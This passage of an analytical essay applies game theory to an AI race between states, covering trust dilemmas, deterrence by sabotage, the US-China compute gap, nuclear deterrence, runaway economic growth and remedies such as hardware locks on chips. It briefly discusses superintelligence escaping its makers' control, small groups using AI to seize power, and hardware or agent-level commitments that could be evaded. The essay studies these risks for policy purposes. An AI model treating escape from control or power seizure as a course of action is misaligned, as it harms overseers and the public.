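Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept two premises of the case for racing, that the first state with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive, but argue that these premises make a race too dangerous to want.

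A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Keeping the rival's spies out would stop it from copying the work to keep pace, but would give it more reason to attack. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who controlled it could use it to overthrow their own government.

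In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They conclude that an agreement would need little enforcement and could work even if verification were far from perfect.

But another of their examples gives a very different answer. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman use this case to show that a state focused on survival may accept a risk to all of humanity. By the same reasoning, the United States should hold back only if it is more than 90 percent sure that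 China will hold back too. The example leaves out war and the danger to American democracy, and including them would lower the figure. Even so, the trust states need could be anywhere between 11 and 90 percent, depending on how bad a victory would be for the winner.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma and changes one payoff at a time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task.

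| Argument | T | R | P | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race makes catastrophe much more likely | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not gain a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They doubt that winning the AI race would give a state a decisive advantage, because a small lead may not be enough and a large one would be hard to keep. Rivals could steal the leading system or sabotage the data centres, and the leader might lose control of its own AI. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

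This is true only in a narrow sense. With the payoffs in the last row, racing is as good as restraint if the other side holds back and better if it does not, so a state with even a slight doubt about its rival should race. Restraint is the better choice only if T falls far enough below R to outweigh that doubt. If T were 2.5, a state would need to be at least two-thirds sure that the other side would hold back to choose restraint.

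Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. They add that human extinction could be worse than domination by a rival, in which case a state might do better to hold back even if the other raced. They also argue, independently of the table, that a state that races convinces its rival to race too, so people who call a race inevitable may help to cause one.

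Two governments can also see different games. One that fears losing control of AI may see a Stag Hunt, while a rival that does not believe in the danger sees a Prisoner's Dilemma. Inspections help in both games. In a Stag Hunt, inspectors need only reassure each side that the other is holding back. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, they must also find a breach early enough for the other side to respond, which is the harder test that Gan applies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want very strong enforcement but concede that there are few concrete proposals for it.

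Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Gan's cost of monitoring does not include this risk. Katzke and Futerman accept that the risk rules out agreements covering AI in general, because military and civilian uses look alike. They are more hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence, since developing it would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learn to spread the work over many smaller sites or use far less compute.

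### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that cannot rely on retaliating after a rival breaks an agreement might instead stop the breach from succeeding. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", named after mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to gain a decisive lead through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. They could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Each side would hold back because it expected its own attempt to fail.

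In the earlier formula, sabotage lowers q. Suppose D is 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and a project left alone has an even chance of a decisive result. Rivals would have to be able to stop about three projects in five to bring q down to the limit of 0.20. They would also have to know about the project in time, so sabotage still requires monitoring.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but doubt that it would be stable. Sabotage can stop a large data centre, but chips and algorithms will keep improving, and developers will eventually be able to do the same work with less hardware. If states learned to protect their projects against cyberattack, their rivals would have only missiles left, and might fire them at a data centre they had wrongly identified. The threat also works only if each government already believes that the others consider advanced AI dangerous enough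 to attack over. Otherwise, a government would press ahead and be surprised by the response. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that states would find it much harder to tell when a rival's AI project had crossed the line than to detect a nuclear attack.

The proposal also brings back part of the problem of 1914. A state that expects sabotage has reason to hide its project or finish it quickly, and a rival that sees the project speeding up has reason to strike early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether this is more dangerous than a race without threats of sabotage, in which a state that was falling behind might attack anyway.

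### The American-Chinese talks

In late September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. The channel could help prevent the mistakes that make sabotage dangerous, because a government that detects a strange attack on its networks could ask about it before responding. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what either country may develop or lets one inspect the other's data centres.

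Negotiators who tried to go further would soon have to agree on which country stays ahead. Gan's pause freezes the gap between the two countries, and the main example assumes that each would still expect an equal share of control afterwards. The country that was behind in AI might not believe this. If it didn't, it would have the same reason to wait as China has in nuclear talks.

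## What would an AI-dominant actor still need from others?

No state or company is yet so far ahead in AI that others could not punish it for breaking its promises. Many claims about an AI-dominant actor are therefore speculative, though some of the losses that restrain today's leader can be measured.

### The gap in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch counts from public release, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, so *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds about two months to the gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as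 models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months.

The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a smaller gap. On the LiveBench test, the best Chinese model scored 81.1 in September and the best American one 83.4, a difference of 3 percent. However, a small difference in scores can represent months of work, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

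The gap in computing power is much wider, though its size depends on what you count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. In production the ratio is about 50 to one, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

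ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the American advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers cut that lead by about half through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. A leader that stopped others from distilling its models might therefore nearly double its lead without speeding up its research.

Even that lead would not make the United States dominant. It was already ahead in 2025, yet it relaxed export restrictions after China limited sales of rare earths.

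### Nuclear retaliation

A nuclear power deters attack by hiding some of its missiles on submarines or mobile launchers. In 2017, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making these missiles easier to destroy. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND warned in 2018 that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by 2040. AI could search satellite images and sonar recordings much faster than human analysts.

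Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in 2025 that even very capable AI would struggle to give an attacker the near-perfect success it would need. The table shows why, assuming that the victim has 100 launchers with one missile each and that the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher does not depend on what happens to the others. The last column also assumes that missile defences stop four out of five surviving missiles.

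| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Chance that no missile gets through the defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 | Under 0.01% | 13% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

An attacker that could destroy 99 percent of a rival's launchers and had good defences would still face an 18 percent chance of being hit. It could not rehearse the attack on the real target, and would have to trust its AI's estimate of the odds. The rival could also use AI to improve its decoys, as Geist argued in a later book.

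But the launchers might not fail independently. If AI found a weakness they all shared, such as a way to disrupt launch orders, they might all fail together. This seems a more plausible route to a disarming attack than finding every launcher, and outsiders have little chance of assessing it.

Nuclear weapons also protect only some bargains. A state might use them to prevent its conquest, but hardly over a tariff or a secret AI project, and most states don't have them. So even if nuclear deterrence survives, a dominant actor could break most of its promises without risking a nuclear response.

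### Chips, minerals and energy from abroad

American companies design the leading AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States, but the United States is still exposed. Energy is a lesser constraint. During the war in Iran in 2026, Epoch judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction but probably would not derail it.

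The suppliers an AI-dominant actor needs may find it hard to use their leverage. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* places TSMC in the American sphere of influence because the company depends on equipment from the United States and its allies.

AI could also shorten the time a leader needs to replace an import. In the earlier example of a hard-to-replace input, State A kept its bargain only if finding a substitute took at least four rounds. If AI cut this to two, State A would gain by cheating. AI seems most likely to speed up research, but mines and chip plants also take time to build. China's experience suggests that replacement is slow without advanced AI. China has strong reasons to make its own memory chips, yet Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, used Chinese memory in only about 16 percent of this year's output, according to 80,000 Hours.

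### Gains from trade, and outgrowing everyone else

A country that makes everything more efficiently than its partners can still gain by trading with them, because it can concentrate on what it does best. But the gain may be very small. If all other countries together produced 1 percent of the world's output, and nothing they made was hard to replace, the leader could take all of it for free and be only about 1 percent richer. So it would lose little if they stopped trading.

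Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether other economies could shrink to this extent. Davidson describes the essay, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, as speculative and tentative.

Economies have recently grown at roughly constant rates, so if two countries grow at the same rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson argues that this could change once machines can do all mental and physical work. Output could then pay for more machine workers, who would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. His illustration uses the equation

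Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so larger economies grow faster. The table applies the equation to a leader with 60 percent of world output that does not trade with the rest. The value of k is invented, and makes the leader start at 6 percent growth a year and the rest at 4 percent.

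| Years | Leader's output | Output of all other countries | Leader's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

By the last row, the leader's output would double again within a month. Davidson thinks the number of factories and robots could plausibly double in weeks eventually, but notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

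The leader also has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about 25 percent, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might raise the American share to about 70 percent, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25 percent share can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, from one third to eight thirds, its share would be 73 percent.

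Cutting off trade would be painful, since no country makes everything it needs. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third. The leader's share of world output would then be unchanged, and at such growth rates its economy might recover quickly.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. If American AI systems told German workers how to build robots in German factories, the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales. He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely version is the United States and its allies extending today's controls on chip exports. The essay leaves out military intervention, which may be the most likely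 response of a rival that saw itself falling behind.

Forethought also describes how a temporary lead might become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead could stay ahead even after others copied its technology. A company could in principle do the same. If it had $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson considers this plausible but unlikely.

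### Joint resistance

The 50 percent threshold assumes that all the other countries act together. Under the same equation, a leader with 40 percent of world output would outgrow two separate blocs of 30 percent each. A leader therefore has reason to keep its rivals divided.

For now, the United States needs partners. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the country cannot match China's scale alone and that only a coalition can. American allies therefore have leverage because they can withhold their help, but they would lose that leverage if their help made the United States large enough to do without them.

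Davidson imagines 100 people with equal wealth. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Each member of the first bloc has reason to oppose the first exclusion, because they could be dropped next. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome this fear. This fear would not restrain a single country, because its government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

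Rivals could also sabotage or attack the leader before it became dominant. This threat would be strongest early on, when they would be least sure that they needed to act.

### Citizens and officials

A government's own courts and citizens can make it keep its word too. American courts struck down the emergency tariffs in 2026 after most foreign governments had declined to retaliate. Davidson expects many Americans to dislike a policy that shut other democracies out of trade and made everyone poorer, including Americans.

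AI could weaken this check as well. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group has always needed many people's cooperation to seize power, and that AI systems could replace those people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken the check even without a coup. A state that no longer depends on its people's taxes, labour and military service has less reason to listen to them.

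Someone would still have to control the machines, and those people could disagree with one another or lose control of the machines. But disagreement among a few rulers would do little to protect other states. The loss of domestic checks on those rulers could therefore matter as much to other states as the loss of their own leverage, and they have few ways to prevent it.

### Why earlier promises are doubtful

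A leader might promise in advance to treat others well once it is dominant. Fearon (1995) and, in more detail, Robert Powell (2006) explained why a state whose power is growing has trouble making such promises believable.

Suppose States A and B share 10 points a round. A will be dominant from the next round, after which B could secure nothing by force. If B fights now, it can secure an equal split, but the fighting would leave each side with only 4 points a round. A offers B 4.5 points a round permanently, which both would prefer to fighting, but nothing will make A keep this promise once it is dominant. The most A can hand over before then is this round's 10 points. At a discount factor of 0.9, fighting is worth 40 points to B, so B fights.

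If B's strength instead declines evenly over five rounds, A can hand over all 10 points each round, which is worth about 41 to B at the start. At every later point, the remaining points are worth more to B than fighting. A also gains, because it gets everything afterwards without a war. So a gradual rise in A's relative power can allow a settlement that a sudden rise would rule out.

This example assumes that B can keep what it receives. Payments would be worth little to B if a dominant A could take them back, much as the promises made to Ukraine in 1994 were worth little once it had no warheads.

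### Proposed remedies

The spread of AI capability would keep any one actor from getting far ahead. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI. The lag in cyber skills is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Whether others can catch up depends on what the leader shares. Epoch AI lists three ways developers with little computing power can do so: inventing better methods faster, copying the leaders' methods, and learning from the leaders' models (distillation). Only the first could put them ahead. The other two work only while they have access to the leader's methods and models. Anthropic, an American developer, says its measures against distillation have cut the data that others harvest by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects them to find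 ways around the measures. Sharing AI capabilities widely also gives them to criminals, and those who download a model still need chips to run it.

Hardware could enforce an agreement more directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a processor to each AI chip that can show what the chip is doing and apply agreed rules. Rival blocs could design the processor together, or each could supply one of two processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors would take apart perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, but if it had tampered with 100, the chance would be only about 10 percent. Training a forbidden model would take many tampered chips, but copying a powerful model out of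 the system might take only one.

Aarne and Petrie assume that retaliation will deter any breach that inspectors can detect, but this assumption fails against a dominant actor. Chips that stop working unless others renew their licence would make a separate punishment unnecessary, but a dominant state could build chips without the lock. The weaker side would also face the risk that whoever designs the processor might hide a flaw that lets it disable the other's chips. The technology is at an early stage, and the Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends building a first fully verifiable data centre.

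If several states shared control of key inputs, such as chipmaking machines, each could cut off a leader that broke its word. The leader would keep the chips it already had, but if its computing power had been doubling every six months, as Gan assumes, a year without new chips would leave it with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise have had. A cutoff would slow a leader still trying to pull away, but would do much less to one already strong enough to seize the factories.

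Governments might also build commitments into AI systems themselves. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed AI agents that refuse to break the law, and Matthijs Maas and a colleague extended the idea to treaties. A government that ran its army and ministries with such agents would find it harder to order a treaty breach. But the government could retrain or replace the agents, and other states would have to check which systems it was running in the places where it least wants inspectors. Forethought mentions AI-enabled commitments among allies but doesn't explain how they would work.

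These remedies are most useful before anyone is dominant. A lock or a treaty-abiding system that took a year to remove would give other states a year's warning, but the warning would help only if they could still respond.

### What each position predicts

The main positions on reciprocity lead to different expectations about such an actor. The last column lists developments that would count against each.

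| Position | What it predicts as one actor pulls ahead | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated dealings (Axelrod, Oye) | It keeps its word only on issues where others can still hurt it enough, however patient it is | It keeps costly promises to states that cannot affect it |
| Institutions (Keohane) | It follows the rules for some time after it could ignore them, because they save effort | It leaves regimes as soon as they become inconvenient |
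| Self-restraint (Ikenberry) | It limits itself early if it fears decline, and less if it expects to lead permanently | It accepts binding limits although it expects no decline |
| Realism | It breaks bargains that no longer serve it, and rivals refuse deals that widen its lead | Rivals help it to pull ahead without protection |
| Rough equality (Hume) | Its treatment of others depends on its goodwill and on whether they are useful | Weak states obtain compliance that it did not want to give |

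Bargains between unequal states tend to become more one-sided before they fail, so worsening terms would be an early warning. But terms can also worsen just because the other state is bargaining well.
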